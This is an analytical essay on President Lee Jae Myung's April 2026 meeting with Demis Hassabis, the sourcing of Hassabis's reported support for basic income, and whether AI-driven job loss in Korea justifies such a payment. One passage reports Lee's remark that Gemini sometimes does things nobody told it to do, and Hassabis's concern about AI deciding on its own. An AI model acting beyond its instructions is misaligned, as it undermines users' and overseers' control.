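# Lee Jae Myung and Demis Hassabis on basic income in an AI economy

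## The meeting at the Blue House on 27 April 2026

On 27 April 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, met Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, at the Blue House, the presidential office in Seoul. Lee told Hassabis that he had been concerned with basic income for more than 20 years, and asked whether the AI era was the time when people would really need it. Hassabis agreed that basic income is needed. He added that the state should also look for ways to provide basic services such as housing, education, transport and health care while using principles of the capital market. Kim Yong-beom, Lee's chief of staff for policy, gave this account to the press after the meeting. The Korea Herald quoted him in a report that also appears as ANKASAM's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*.

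Basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or a work requirement. Korean usage is the same. SPRI's *인공지능과 기본소득*, a presentation on AI and basic income from a Korean software-policy institute, defines it as an equal sum that the state pays to each person, with nothing required in return. Basic services are necessities that the state provides or guarantees to everyone, free or at low cost. A government can provide both, but must fund them from one budget.

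Lee came to politics from law and local activism. According to the career summary of the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, he opened a law practice in 1989, ran a civic group in Seongnam, a city near Seoul, and was its mayor from 2010 to 2018. He then governed Gyeonggi, the province around the capital, until 2021, led the Democratic Party and became president in 2025. *Lee pushes ahead with basic income plan* (Financial News, 2026) dates his advocacy of basic income to his time as mayor. The "more than 20 years" he claimed in front of Hassabis would have to start before he held any office.

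Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (김, 2026, *하사비스 CEO, 구글딥마인드 떠난다*, ZDNet Korea).

In July 2026 Kim Yong-beom called access to AI a basic right and described the state as a referee that designs and regulates markets, according to 서울신문's *김용범 “AI는 기본권…국민 누구도 배제 없이 국가가 챙겨야”* (2026). He sat in on the April meeting, so his account of it is first-hand, but he also works for Lee.

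Hassabis came to Seoul to mark the tenth anniversary of a match there between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, and the Korean master Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won the five-game match in March 2016. Lee Sedol won the fourth game, and people still remember the match partly for that win, according to The Korea Times's *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, and that many experts had thought this was a decade away. He had not been back to Korea in ten years. His programme included a public talk with Lee Sedol on 29 April and a short game against another top player, Shin Jinseo, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea...Meets President Lee for AI Cooperation*.

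On 24 April the Blue House said that Lee and Hassabis would discuss advances in AI, innovation in science and technology, and the responsible use of AI, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee to Meet "AlphaGo Creator" Google DeepMind CEO on April 27*. The announced agenda did not include basic income. The Blue House presented the meeting as part of a series with AI companies. Lee had met Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in October 2025, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank in November.

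### The conversation

The meeting began at three in the afternoon with small talk about Go. Lee told Hassabis that he was famous in Korea and that Lee Sedol's defeat had shocked the whole country. He asked whether anyone could beat AlphaGo now. Hassabis thought it would be extremely difficult, though a person and an AI playing together might have a chance against an AI. Lee then said that Korea was investing heavily in AI without being certain where it would lead. He said it might improve human welfare or lead to attacks on people and a threat to peace. Hassabis answered that he had worked on AI for 30 years for the sake of science and medicine, and acknowledged that the risks were real.

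Lee then asked about Gemini, Google's AI model. He said he used it often but had heard that it sometimes did things nobody had told it to do, and he wondered whether that was a bug. In the version printed in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*, Hassabis replied that such models can go in a slightly different direction when the instructions are imprecise. He said the most important thing was to build in safeguards, which he called "guardrails". He expected them to become essential as AI systems become autonomous agents and, later, as AGI arrives.

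The rest of the conversation is known through Kim's briefing. Lee Sung Jun recounted it in order in *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, a report for the Diplomacy Journal. Hassabis named two dangers, that people will use AI maliciously and that AI systems will make decisions on their own. He wanted the international community to agree on minimum guardrails covering AI systems from design to security. President Lee said the world badly lacks the international norms it needs for safe AI. Hassabis agreed, and said they are hard to get because competition is intensifying between companies and between the United States and China. He suggested that countries such as Korea, the United States and Singapore work out a framework together. By July he had a more definite plan for a US-led international body to check the safety of AI systems, as 이데일리 reported in *인류,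 AGI에 대비해야* (2026).

Lee then asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come. Hassabis, who describes AGI as AI with all human cognitive abilities, expected it within five years, possibly by 2030, and thought it would change society far more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Kim is not the only source for this forecast, because Hassabis also made it in public that day. The Asia Business Daily's *CEO Hassabis* quotes him as saying at a signing ceremony with the science ministry that both the impact and the speed would be ten times those of the Industrial Revolution. A month later he gave a timeline of four years or even less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

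Any predicted date for AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and DeepMind offered no concrete definition at the anniversary event in Seoul, as Digital Today observed in *Google DeepMind says AGI frontier will open a new renaissance*. Hassabis's description sets a very high bar because it includes all cognitive abilities. An AI system that could do most of the work in an accounts department would not yet be AGI if it failed at some task that any child can do. Job losses could therefore come well before 2030 even if AGI comes later. The description also covers only cognition, so an employer would need robots as well to automate the physical part of work in factories, kitchens and hospitals.

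Kim reported that both men thought AI could help with low growth, climate change and health care, and that both feared its use in war and its effect on inequality. Lee then stressed that Korea had to prepare for unemployment. Hassabis would not predict how many jobs AI would affect, but he said that the world needs a new economic model that rethinks what work is and how to redistribute wealth.

Lee then asked his question about basic income, and Hassabis gave the answer described above. Kim said that they discussed the subject "at length", but the published quotations from his briefing are only a few sentences long. They include no sum of money, starting date or source of funds, and no explanation of what Hassabis meant by principles of the capital market.

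Hassabis also suggested that if robots replace workers and output per worker rises, some of the gain should go to supporting workers. In Lee Sung Jun's version, the support would go to the workers who train the robots, a much smaller group than those the robots displace.

Lee ended by describing his plan for a "Global AI Hub" in Korea, a centre through which governments, companies and international organisations would spread the benefits of AI. He asked DeepMind to join as a core partner. Hassabis praised the plan and said he hoped Google could take part. He gave Lee a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had signed.

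The practical results concerned research. DeepMind and the Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding on science, the training of AI researchers and AI safety, Financial News reported in *Hassabis* (2026). Google committed to setting up an "AI Campus" in its Seoul offices, where Korean scientists can work with its staff and use its models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) lists Seoul National University and the technical university KAIST among the first likely partners. Kim said that the campus would open within the year and that Google immediately agreed to the Korean side's request to send at least ten researchers.

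### The evidence that Hassabis agreed

Reporters quoted the opening remarks directly. The Asia Business Daily's earlier story, *President Lee*, which includes nothing from Kim's briefing, covers the exchanges on Go, Gemini and guardrails but doesn't mention jobs or basic income. Kim is the only source for what Hassabis reportedly said about basic income.

Kim's briefing exists as an official statement in Korean, which the regulatory news service MLex carried below its English summary, *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis is an English speaker, but Kim summarised him in Korean, and newspapers then translated that summary into English. A second English version in The Asia Business Daily has "market principles" where the first has principles of capital markets, and in Lee Sung Jun's text the president asks whether Korea needs AI now, evidently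 a slip for basic income. It would therefore be unwise to rely on any single phrase, but in each of these reports that covers his answer, Hassabis agrees about basic income and then goes on to services.

In a very short post on X two days later, Hassabis (2026) wrote that he and Lee had had a "thoughtful exchange about AI safety" and about using AI to advance science. Neither the post nor DeepMind's announcement of 27 April, which includes a photograph of the two men together, mentions basic income. *S. Korea's President Lee, Google DeepMind CEO discuss responsible use of AI* (2026), an English-language Yonhap story republished by Lokmat Times, also omits basic income but includes the remark about a new economic model.

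These omissions are weak evidence against Kim's account. DeepMind's announcement presented a research partnership with a science ministry, so it was unlikely to discuss cash payments to citizens, and a three-sentence post leaves out most of what is said in a meeting. Kim was also speaking on the record. Google's head of public policy, Wilson White, and the head of Google Korea had both attended the conversation and would have known if he had invented the answer.

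Neither Hassabis nor his company endorsed basic income in these texts, so "DeepMind backs basic income" goes further than the evidence. The setting also limits what his reported yes shows about his views. Lee was a head of state asking a guest about a cause he had championed for years, and in one translation he phrased the question to expect a yes ("isn't now the time"). Hassabis was there to conclude an agreement with Lee's government and had nothing to lose by agreeing. Kim had good reason to report the yes prominently. Hassabis probably said something favourable about basic income, but the briefing doesn't show whether he would defend a universal payment of any particular size.

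According to Kim, Hassabis wanted both basic income and services, and did not say how much of each. In the Korea Herald's translation, Hassabis accepts basic income first, and the services follow with the words "while adding" and "also". Lee Sung Jun's version has the same order and the same "adding". The agreement takes up half a sentence, while the part about services has four examples and a puzzling condition about capital markets, so the exchange is easy to misread as a polite disagreement in which Lee proposed cash and Hassabis offered services instead. Hassabis may well care more about services, but Kim did not report that he preferred them to cash.

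## The "new economic model" in Korean press reports and in Hassabis's own words

Kim Yong-beom told reporters that Lee and Hassabis had discussed basic income at length, but editors led with other subjects. The Asia Business Daily headlined Lee's doubt about whether AI would benefit human welfare and peace, followed by Hassabis's remark that safety mechanisms are essential. The Korea Herald's headline, in the ANKASAM repost, was about the future of AI and guardrails. The Lokmat Times ran Yonhap's story under "responsible use of AI", and MLex led with global norms. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks expanded AI cooperation with Google DeepMind* opened with the new partnership, which is meant to help K-Moonshot, a government project that applies AI and science to national problems.

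These choices were reasonable because Lee and Hassabis discussed safeguards in front of reporters, who could quote them directly, while the remarks on basic income reached the press second-hand. The partnership also came with a signed document, and nobody committed to anything on basic income. Still, a reader who saw only the headlines would not have known that basic income came up.

The Asia Business Daily put basic income in a subheading, "Discussion of Basic Income Introduction". That goes further than the article itself, because introducing basic income means starting to pay it, and Kim mentioned no plan to do so. The Korea Herald was more careful, listing basic income among the topics in its first sentence and then quoting Kim on what each man said.

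Financial News' *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), an editorial published at 18:40 on the day of the meeting, does not mention jobs, basic income or redistribution. It presents Hassabis as one of a series of technology executives who need Korea's memory chips and manufacturing data. It calls for Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, for better pay for scientists and engineers, and for more private investment. Its one sentence on the content of the talks closely follows the agenda that the Blue House had announced three days earlier, so the newspaper may not have used Kim's briefing at all. Yonhap's story, which does quote the briefing, appeared on the Lokmat Times site only about ten minutes before the editorial, so the newspaper would have had little time to use the briefing.

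| Report | Subject of the headline | Basic income | Hassabis's reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily, both versions | AI's effect on welfare and peace; safeguards | In a subheading and the text | Agrees, and mentions state services combined with market or capital-market principles |
| Korea Herald, via ANKASAM | AI's future and guardrails | In the first sentence and the text | Agrees, and adds basic services |
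| Yonhap, via Lokmat Times | Responsible use of AI | Absent | Agrees that a new economic model is needed |
| Lee Sung Jun, Diplomacy Journal | The meeting itself; cooperation in technology | In the text, with Lee's question garbled | Agrees, and adds basic services |
| Financial News, editorial | Korea as an AI power | Absent | None given |

Korean-language papers faced a similar choice in June, when The Economist published an interview with Lee. He told the magazine that part of the AI boom's excess profits, meaning profits above what a competitive market would normally yield, should go to ordinary citizens, and that this called for a new mechanism such as basic income. Pressian, a progressive news site, put basic income in its headline. Segye Ilbo, a conservative-leaning daily, referred in its headline to a "device" for distributing the profits and mentioned basic income in the first paragraph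 of the article. Two headlines are too few to show that Korean papers divide along political lines on this subject.

### Differences between the translations

The Asia Business Daily published two English versions of what is plainly one Korean article. In the first, Hassabis calls the 2016 Go match "an important match to win", and in the second he calls it just an important match. The science minister is named Baek in the first and Bae in the second, and the head of Google Korea has a different name in each. These differences are minor, but the sentences on economic policy are also translated inconsistently.

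Hassabis's puzzling condition about markets is one example. The Korea Herald, Lee Sung Jun and one Asia Business Daily version all have "capital market" or "capital markets", while the other Asia Business Daily version has "market principles". Kim very probably said "capital market". The Korean for that is *jabon sijang*, and *sijang* alone means market, so a translator who skipped one word would write "market principles". The other three could be wrong only if several translators had each added the same word. Hassabis's own words in English may have been different, since an interpreter and a note-taker stood between him and Kim's summary.

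The extra word, "capital", changes the idea considerably. Market principles could mean that several providers compete and people choose among them, as when a family uses a state voucher at the school it prefers. In the capital market, investors buy and sell shares, bonds and other claims on future income, so its principles would concern how a state pays for housing or hospitals and who earns the return.

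The translations also differ on how firmly Hassabis wanted the state to act. In Lee Sung Jun's text, the state "should provide" basic services, and only the use of capital-market principles needs further thought. In the Korea Herald's translation, the combination of the two is something to consider. The Asia Business Daily has him mentioning "approaches". The weaker reading is safer, because in two of the three versions the services are an idea to look into, as one would expect from a visiting executive talking to a president about that president's budget.

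The oddest difference probably comes from the Korean word *jeongui*, which means both "definition" and "justice". In both Asia Business Daily versions and in the Yonhap story, Hassabis wants an economic model that redefines work, or rethinks its definition, and deals with the redistribution of wealth. In Lee Sung Jun's text, he wants one that considers "job justice and wealth redistribution". Context normally shows speakers which meaning is intended, but here it doesn't, because "justice" fits well beside "redistribution".

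"Definition" is still the better reading, because the other translations support it and Lee Sung Jun's text has a similar mistake elsewhere. It repeatedly calls Hassabis "Representative Hassabis", evidently from *daepyo*, a title that can mean a representative or the head of a company. The two readings lead to different policies. If the question is how to define work, a government might ask whether looking after an elderly parent counts as work and deserves an income. Job justice would be more about who keeps a job when a company automates, and what the company owes to those who lose theirs.

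It is harder to tell whether Hassabis wanted the gains from robots to support workers in general, as in The Asia Business Daily, or only those who train robots, as in Lee Sung Jun's text. Reporters tend to drop such details when summarising and have little reason to invent them, so Kim may well have specified workers who train robots. But Lee Sung Jun's text is the least reliable of the English versions.

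Under the narrower version, a welder whose movements a robot learned to copy would receive part of the income from the robot's work, as a return on that contribution. A warehouse worker who lost a job to the same kind of machine but never trained one would get nothing. The broader version would cover both workers. Neither version would cover a student or a full-time carer, so the suggestion is separate from basic income whichever version is right.

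### Whose idea the new economic model was

The Yonhap story comes close to describing the meeting as a shared call for a new economic model. It says Lee stressed the need to prepare for changes in the job market, "while Hassabis agreed on the need for a new economic model". "Agreed" suggests that Lee had proposed the model first, but in the other accounts of Kim's briefing, Lee raises unemployment, Hassabis responds with the new economic model, and Lee then brings up basic income.

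Kim listed views that the two men shared about the benefits and dangers of AI, but did not include the new economic model. Hassabis suggested the model and Lee suggested basic income, and Kim reported no objection from either man to the other's suggestion.

The distinction matters because a person can accept either idea without the other. A new economic model could mean a shorter working week, public ownership of AI companies or a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one, with no universal payment. A small basic income paid out of ordinary taxes would leave wages, ownership and working hours much as they are, and few economists would call that a new model. Hassabis's agreement that basic income is needed is therefore the only link between the two ideas in Kim's account, and the Yonhap story omits it.

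By June, Lee was using similar language. The "new mechanism" he wanted in the Economist interview, with basic income as one possible example, is close to Hassabis's new model. That interview is better evidence that the two men think alike than anything in the April reports. Lee also said that the money should come from the excess profits of the AI boom, which Hassabis had not said, according to Kim.

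Google DeepMind (2026) was more optimistic about jobs in its partnership announcement on the day of the meeting, describing Korea as a country where AI is becoming "the foundation for future employment and innovation". A company can believe this and also worry about unemployment, but DeepMind published only the optimistic view.

### What Hassabis has said in public

Hassabis had talked about new economic systems before he went to Seoul. In the last 2025 episode of the Google DeepMind podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him how society should be reorganised after AGI. She mentioned that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg expected the exchange of labour for resources to stop working as it does now. According to an unofficial transcript, Hassabis replied that he would not be surprised if society needed new economic systems, both to get through the change and to spread the benefits widely.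 He said universal basic income was maybe "part of the solution", but that it was only what people can model at present and there might be far better systems.

That lukewarm endorsement is consistent with Kim's report that Hassabis said yes, since someone who thinks basic income is part of the answer can agree that people will need it. But Lee has made basic income a central cause of his career, while Hassabis was treating it as a preliminary idea.

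As an alternative, he described to Fry a kind of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. Each person would get credits to vote with, and a community might choose between spending a sum on a playground or on an extra classroom. Someone could then measure how much people liked the result, and those who had repeatedly voted for popular projects would have more influence in the next vote. Hassabis said he had heard economist friends brainstorming about this, so it was hardly a worked-out proposal.

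The extra influence can undercut the help that credits give to minorities. Suppose 900 people in a town want a playground and 100, mostly elderly, want a bus to the clinic. If everyone can save credits for what matters most to them, the 100 can put all of theirs on the bus and may win if the others spread theirs over several projects. But if the playground wins and a survey finds that most people like it, the 900 gain influence and the 100 lose it, even though the 100 were right about what they needed. Over several rounds, the bus would become less and less likely. Such a system also only decides how to spend money that a community already has, so it would not replace anyone's wages.

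Hassabis's answer to Fry on the podcast loosely resembles the second half of his answer in Seoul. In both conversations he moved quickly from cash for individuals to things that people use together, and the classroom he mentioned to Fry is a public service. But the residents choose in the podcast example, whereas Kim's account has the state providing services. Apart from the classroom, nothing in his answer to Fry resembles state provision of housing, transport or health care.

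The podcast may also help explain the remark about markets. Hassabis told Fry that the "capitalist system" would help to make AI companies behave responsibly, because business customers would want to know what limits an AI agent had. If he said something similar in Seoul, an interpreter could have turned it into "capital market", and the looser translation, "market principles", would be closer to what he meant. This is a guess, and his remarks elsewhere on pension and sovereign wealth funds suggest that he meant actual investment.

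In January 2026 he discussed the subject again at Davos, in a session with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made with speech-recognition software. When the moderator asked whether governments understood the scale of what was coming, Hassabis said that nowhere near enough work was going on and that he was constantly surprised at how few professional economists were thinking about it. He said there might be ways to distribute the new wealth "more fairly", but he didn't know whether the right institutions existed. He didn't mention basic income or any other scheme in this answer.

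He added that the economic question might be easier to solve than the question of where people will find meaning and purpose if not in their jobs. He was optimistic about that too, pointing out that people already devote themselves to art and extreme sports without much thought of money. His previous point gives reason to doubt this ranking, because the economic problem is not easy if no institution is able to share out the gains. Redistributing a country's wealth also requires collective action, while people can look for a new purpose on their own.

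The Davos answer does support Kim's account on two points. Hassabis wanted to share the wealth more fairly, and he was thinking about what would remain of work. The second concern is another reason to prefer "definition of work" to "job justice". He had also told Fry that working life would change as much as it did with the move away from agriculture.

A month later he spoke to Fortune about "radical abundance", a future in which AI has helped to cure major diseases and solve the energy crisis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported his views on medicine, space travel and the reorganisation of Google's research, but nothing on who would own the abundance or how it would reach people. Hassabis also predicted a "new golden era of discovery", much like the "new golden age of scientific discovery" he described to the president in Seoul,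 according to Lee Sung Jun's report of the meeting. He had also already given Fry the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that he repeated in Seoul.

The parts of Kim's briefing that can be compared with what Hassabis says elsewhere match well, often almost phrase for phrase. This makes it more likely that Kim was also accurate about the new economic model and the redistribution of wealth. The match is weaker support for Kim's account of the answer on basic income, because Kim had a reason to make that answer sound warmer than it was.

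In July 2026 Hassabis published an essay on X and LinkedIn about a framework for steering the development of AI. In a passage that Manton Reece quoted on his blog, Hassabis asks what new economic models people will need "to help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world". He then asks about values, meaning and purpose, and about how the human condition might change. This passage is the clearest support for Kim's account of the new economic model, because it is in Hassabis's own words and the wording is nearly the same as Kim's. But Hassabis was still posing the matter as a question three months after his long discussion with Lee, and the passage does not mention basic income.

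Post-scarcity means that goods have become so cheap and plentiful that almost everybody can have what they need with little human labour. Hassabis told Fry that nearly free energy from nuclear fusion could help bring this about, and wondered what would then happen to money. The idea is in tension with basic income, which is a payment of money and is useful only while people have to buy things. Post-scarcity also applies better to some goods than to others. Cheap energy and robots could make a flat in Seoul much cheaper to build, but they would not create more land in the city centre, so tenants would still compete to live there.

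Hassabis and Lee may also have had different dates in mind. Lee asked whether the AI era is the time for basic income or, in one translation, whether that time is now. At Davos, Hassabis said he expected AI to disrupt some jobs and create others over the next five years or so, as new technologies usually do, and he called what comes after AGI "uncharted territory". He was also talking about the world after AGI in the podcast and the July essay, and in Seoul he said he expected AGI within five years. He could therefore have sincerely agreed with Lee while thinking of the 2030s. Lee's term ends in 2030, so his case for basic income has to rest on what AI is doing to Korean workers before then.

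## Lee's argument that AI makes basic income necessary

Basic income is defined by five principles: the payment is in cash, regular, individual, universal and unconditional. *기본소득 도입의 조건과 과제* (Kang et al., 2021), a Korean state research institute's study of what introducing a basic income would take, uses the same five and adds a sixth, that the payment should be enough to live on. A payment that meets only the first five is a partial basic income.

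Each part of the definition excludes some kind of support that governments already provide. Free school meals are not cash, a child allowance does not go to everyone, and unemployment benefit has conditions. The Korean government's first pandemic relief payment, in 2020, went to households (1 million won for a family of four) and came only once. Lee said in July 2021 that it would have been a basic income if it had gone equally to individuals, once a year or once a month (full statement in Koo, *[Full Text] Lee Jae-myung*).

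A negative income tax is easier to confuse with basic income, because the two can leave people with the same money. The state sets an income threshold and pays anyone below it part of the difference. Suppose the threshold is 2 million won a month and the state makes up half the gap. Someone with no income gets 1 million won, someone who earns 1 million gets 500,000, and someone who earns 2 million gets nothing. The state could reach the same result by paying everyone 1 million won and taxing the first 2 million won of earnings at 50%. The person who earns 1 million would then receive 1 million and pay 500,000 in tax.

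In practice, a basic income and a negative income tax differ in timing and budget size. The state pays a basic income without first checking what a person has earned, so a worker who loses a job in March doesn't have to wait for an assessment. But the state also pays many people who return the full amount in tax, so a basic income looks far more expensive than a negative income tax with the same effect.

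Each scheme Lee has run so far fails to meet at least one part of the definition. In Seongnam and later in Gyeonggi, he paid 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter in a local currency that expires. His government's rural basic income gives residents 150,000 won a month in gift vouchers in 17 of the 69 counties the state classes as losing population, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026). In 2021 he said the state could reach a full basic income by starting with a small sum for everyone and raising it, or by starting with a larger sum for some groups and adding more groups.

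### The argument in Lee's own statements

Lee has made his case in pieces, over several years of speeches and interviews. Put together, it has four steps:

1. AI and robots will do much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. A welfare system that assumes everyone can work will then fail.
3. A payment with no conditions would fill the gap.
4. AI will also make the country rich enough to afford it.

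Lee was bluntest about the loss of work on 29 January 2026. Hyundai Motor had shown a humanoid robot, Atlas, and its union had declared that not one robot would enter a plant without a labor-management agreement. Lee replied that nobody can avoid a massive cart once it is coming. Asia Economy's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots, Lee Says "The Massive Wheel Cannot* (2026) reports that he described robots working around the clock in dark factories, owners of the means of production growing enormously rich, and most people struggling to find jobs.

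Lee made this criticism of welfare in May 2025, during the presidential campaign. He wrote that welfare assumes "everyone can work" and helps only those left behind, an approach with clear limits once AI and robots lead production. Asia Economy published the statement in *Lee Jae Myung Unveils Vision for Basic Society*. Some welfare researchers have similar worries. In *기술변화가 초래하는 사회적 위험과 정책 대응*, an article in a Korean welfare journal, Kim Ki-tae (2026) lists the disappearance of work among the new social risks from digital technology.

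Lee's 2021 pledge connects failing welfare to basic income, which he called the most effective policy for a society where jobs disappear and inequality grows. He addressed funding in early 2025, when he told a panel of AI experts that guaranteeing everyone's basic livelihood takes financial capacity and that AI would "open that path", according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges*.

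The steps lead to basic income less directly than the list suggests. In May 2025 and January 2026, Lee's answer to automation was a "basic society", his wider programme of income and services. He had also left basic income out of his presidential pledges. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung Will Not Pursue Basic Income Pledge*, a campaign official said in April 2025 that growth came first and that the team had never discussed a universal payment as a pledge. Lee linked AI to basic income specifically in his question to Hassabis, and again in his interview with The Economist in June 2026. Even there, Yoon and Jeon (2026), in *Conflicting messages on 'excess profits' sow public confusion*, paraphrase him as saying only that a basic income funded from excess profits "could be a highly useful policy option", not that it was necessary.

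### Whether AI is removing paid work

Most Korean research on AI and employment estimates which jobs AI could affect, not which jobs have gone. Jang Ji-yeon of the Korea Labor Institute reviewed this research in *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper written in the autumn of 2025. In one study, Jang and colleagues took scores for how well generative AI can perform each task in an occupation and matched them to a Korean employment survey. They put 9.8% of Korean workers in occupations where the scores are uniformly high, which means AI could do nearly the whole job. Another 15.9% were in occupations where the average score is low but the scores vary widely, which means AI could do some tasks and help the worker with the rest.

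They also tried a measure that combines an occupation's exposure to AI with how much AI complements the worker. On that measure, about 25% of Korean jobs have high exposure and low complementarity, so automation is likely. Many of these are clerical and sales jobs. Another 25% have high exposure but also high complementarity, especially among professionals and managers. Roughly 29 million people work in Korea, so the two methods' estimates of automatable jobs differ by more than four million.

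Both estimates use exposure scores from 2023 or earlier, and AI can do much more now, so they probably understate the jobs at risk. They are also of little use for assessing Lee's dark factories, because scores of this kind usually rate production jobs as having low exposure. Korea already has more robots per worker than any other country (1,012 for every 10,000 employees, by the figures Jang cites) and still has factory work for people. But earlier robots could do only a narrow set of movements, and Hyundai wants humanoid robots because they could do many more.

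At the time of writing, Jang knew of no study of Korean data confirming that AI had reduced employment, and workers at firms that had adopted AI were not leaving at the higher rates some researchers had expected. New jobs might have made up for the lost ones, or AI might not have replaced workers yet. Adoption figures support the second explanation. By 2025, 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, about twice the American share, but only 6% of larger companies surveyed had adopted AI at the company level in 2023. Companies cut jobs when they reorganise production, and few had reorganised it around AI.

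Jang does describe some that had. After a maker of electronic components began using AI to inspect its products, the number of inspectors fell from 20–30 to two or three. Those who stayed did work closer to an engineer's, managing the AI system and analysing its data. In game and webtoon studios, image generators cut the time to create a character from more than a week to a day, and the number of designers with three to six years' experience fell.

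The trouble is clearest among young people. The employment rate for Koreans aged 15 to 29 was 45.1% in August 2025, down 1.6 percentage points in a year and the sixteenth monthly fall in a row. Jang blames this partly on companies that hire fewer people because they expect AI to improve, but the rate alone doesn't show that. *AI 확산과 청년고용 위축*, a Bank of Korea study published in October 2025, gives stronger evidence of a link to AI. Over three years, this age group lost about 211,000 jobs, about 208,000 of them in industries with high exposure to AI. People in their fifties gained about 209,000 jobs over the same period, most of them in those industries.

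There are fewer young Koreans each year, which explains some of the fall but not why nearly all of it came in the exposed industries. A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom could explain part of that, but it fits less well with the gains among older workers, whom a general slump should also have hurt. A more natural explanation is that AI does the routine tasks companies used to give juniors and makes experienced staff more productive.

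American payroll data support that reading. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose study Jang summarises, compared workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, up to July 2025. Total employment kept growing, but in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by more than 9% among those aged 35 to 49. In the least exposed occupations, young workers did about as well as older ones. The losses were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment grew where they use it to assist workers.

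By 2025, AI had probably begun to close some routes into work for young people. That is serious, but it is far from a situation in which most people struggle to find a job. The rest of the first step in Lee's argument is a forecast, and it depends heavily on how fast AI changes the job market.

Hassabis expects the job losses to take longer than some of his competitors do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Hassabis told Bloomberg in January 2026 that his estimate "would be a lot longer", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. He said that AI has "jagged intelligence", very good at some things and poor at others, and that a system that can do 95% of a task is not good enough because someone still has to do the rest. Three months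 later in Seoul, he would not tell Lee how many jobs AI would affect.

AI did not take over all the quality inspection at the component maker, and two or three people still look after it, but around nine in ten of the inspectors' jobs went. When several people do the same work, an AI system that handles most of it lets the employer keep just one of them for the difficult remainder. Hassabis's 95% point is therefore a much better reason to expect an office of ten to keep one worker than to expect it to keep all ten.

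The speed of job losses matters even more in Korea because the population is ageing. Jang cites an official projection that the working-age population will shrink from 36.6 million in 2023 to 27.2 million in 2044, a fall of 26%. If AI removed a quarter of all jobs evenly over those two decades, there would be about as many jobs per person of working age as before, though unemployed people might lack the skills for the jobs that retirees left. If AI removed the same number in five years, the working-age population would have shrunk by only about 6%, and several million people would be out of work unless new jobs appeared.

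Lee compared the Hyundai union to workers who wanted to smash machines when the steam engine arrived. The comparison is good evidence that workers rarely stop a profitable technology. But the steam engine didn't leave most people without jobs, so the comparison counts against the forecast he drew from it. At the same meeting, he urged people to learn new skills and adjust quickly, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026). That advice is much more useful if there will be other jobs to move to.

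Lee's argument doesn't require mass unemployment, though. Many economists expect AI to lower labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to wages rather than to profits, interest and rent. Jang notes that earlier technologies mostly raised workers' real incomes by making them more productive, whereas AI may do more to replace them. People could then keep their jobs while a growing share of output goes to shareholders. Lee's remark about owners growing rich is about this shift. It is more plausible than the claim that most people will be unable to find work, but it concerns distribution, which a government could address with higher taxes on capital and no basic income.

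### Why the payment should be unconditional

Lee's criticism of existing welfare is more convincing. Someone who loses a job after ten years can claim unemployment benefit, but a recent graduate who has never been hired cannot, because they have paid nothing into employment insurance. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the youth figures suggest, the benefit will not reach the people AI affects first.

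Tax-funded assistance also has gaps. Kang and colleagues found that the Korean system reduces poverty too little because its means tests are too strict, especially those on assets. Lee made the same point in 2021 with the case of a mother and two daughters in Songpa, a district of Seoul, who killed themselves in poverty in 2014. He argued that 300,000 won a month would have saved them. A payment to everyone would reach families who fill in the wrong form or own a disqualifying asset. It also wouldn't shrink when someone takes a part-time job, so it suits people who move in and out of work. These are good arguments for an unconditional payment, but they don't depend on AI.

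They also don't show that the payment has to be universal. Kang and colleagues concluded that the existing system has ample room to expand without being replaced. A government could relax the asset tests, pay first-time jobseekers an allowance, or adopt a negative income tax, and each would reach many of the people Lee has in mind at a lower cost. It could also pay a participation income to people who do something socially useful, even if it isn't paid work, such as looking after a parent with dementia. This fits Hassabis's interest in redefining work better than basic income does, although officials would have to decide what counts as useful.

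Lee Han-joo, an economist who designed the 2021 pledge, argued in July 2026 that anyone who fails to adapt to AI could become vulnerable and that the state should reorganise its policy around a basic society, according to 이데일리. He stressed the rights to access finance and learning. These would help people find a new place in the economy, whereas a basic income would support them if there were none.

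Lee's second argument for the payment concerns spending rather than need. He told Park and Gu, in *[Lee Jae-myung Interview] "Yoon Seok-yeol, a Past-Oriented 'Knife-Wielding' Specialist* that basic income is economic policy, not cash welfare. In the pledge a month later, he said that productivity was higher than ever but people couldn't afford to consume enough. On this argument, companies that replace their workers with robots eventually run short of customers, because robots don't buy goods. The Hyundai union gave much the same warning in January 2026, saying that unmanned factories would upset the balance between supply and consumption.

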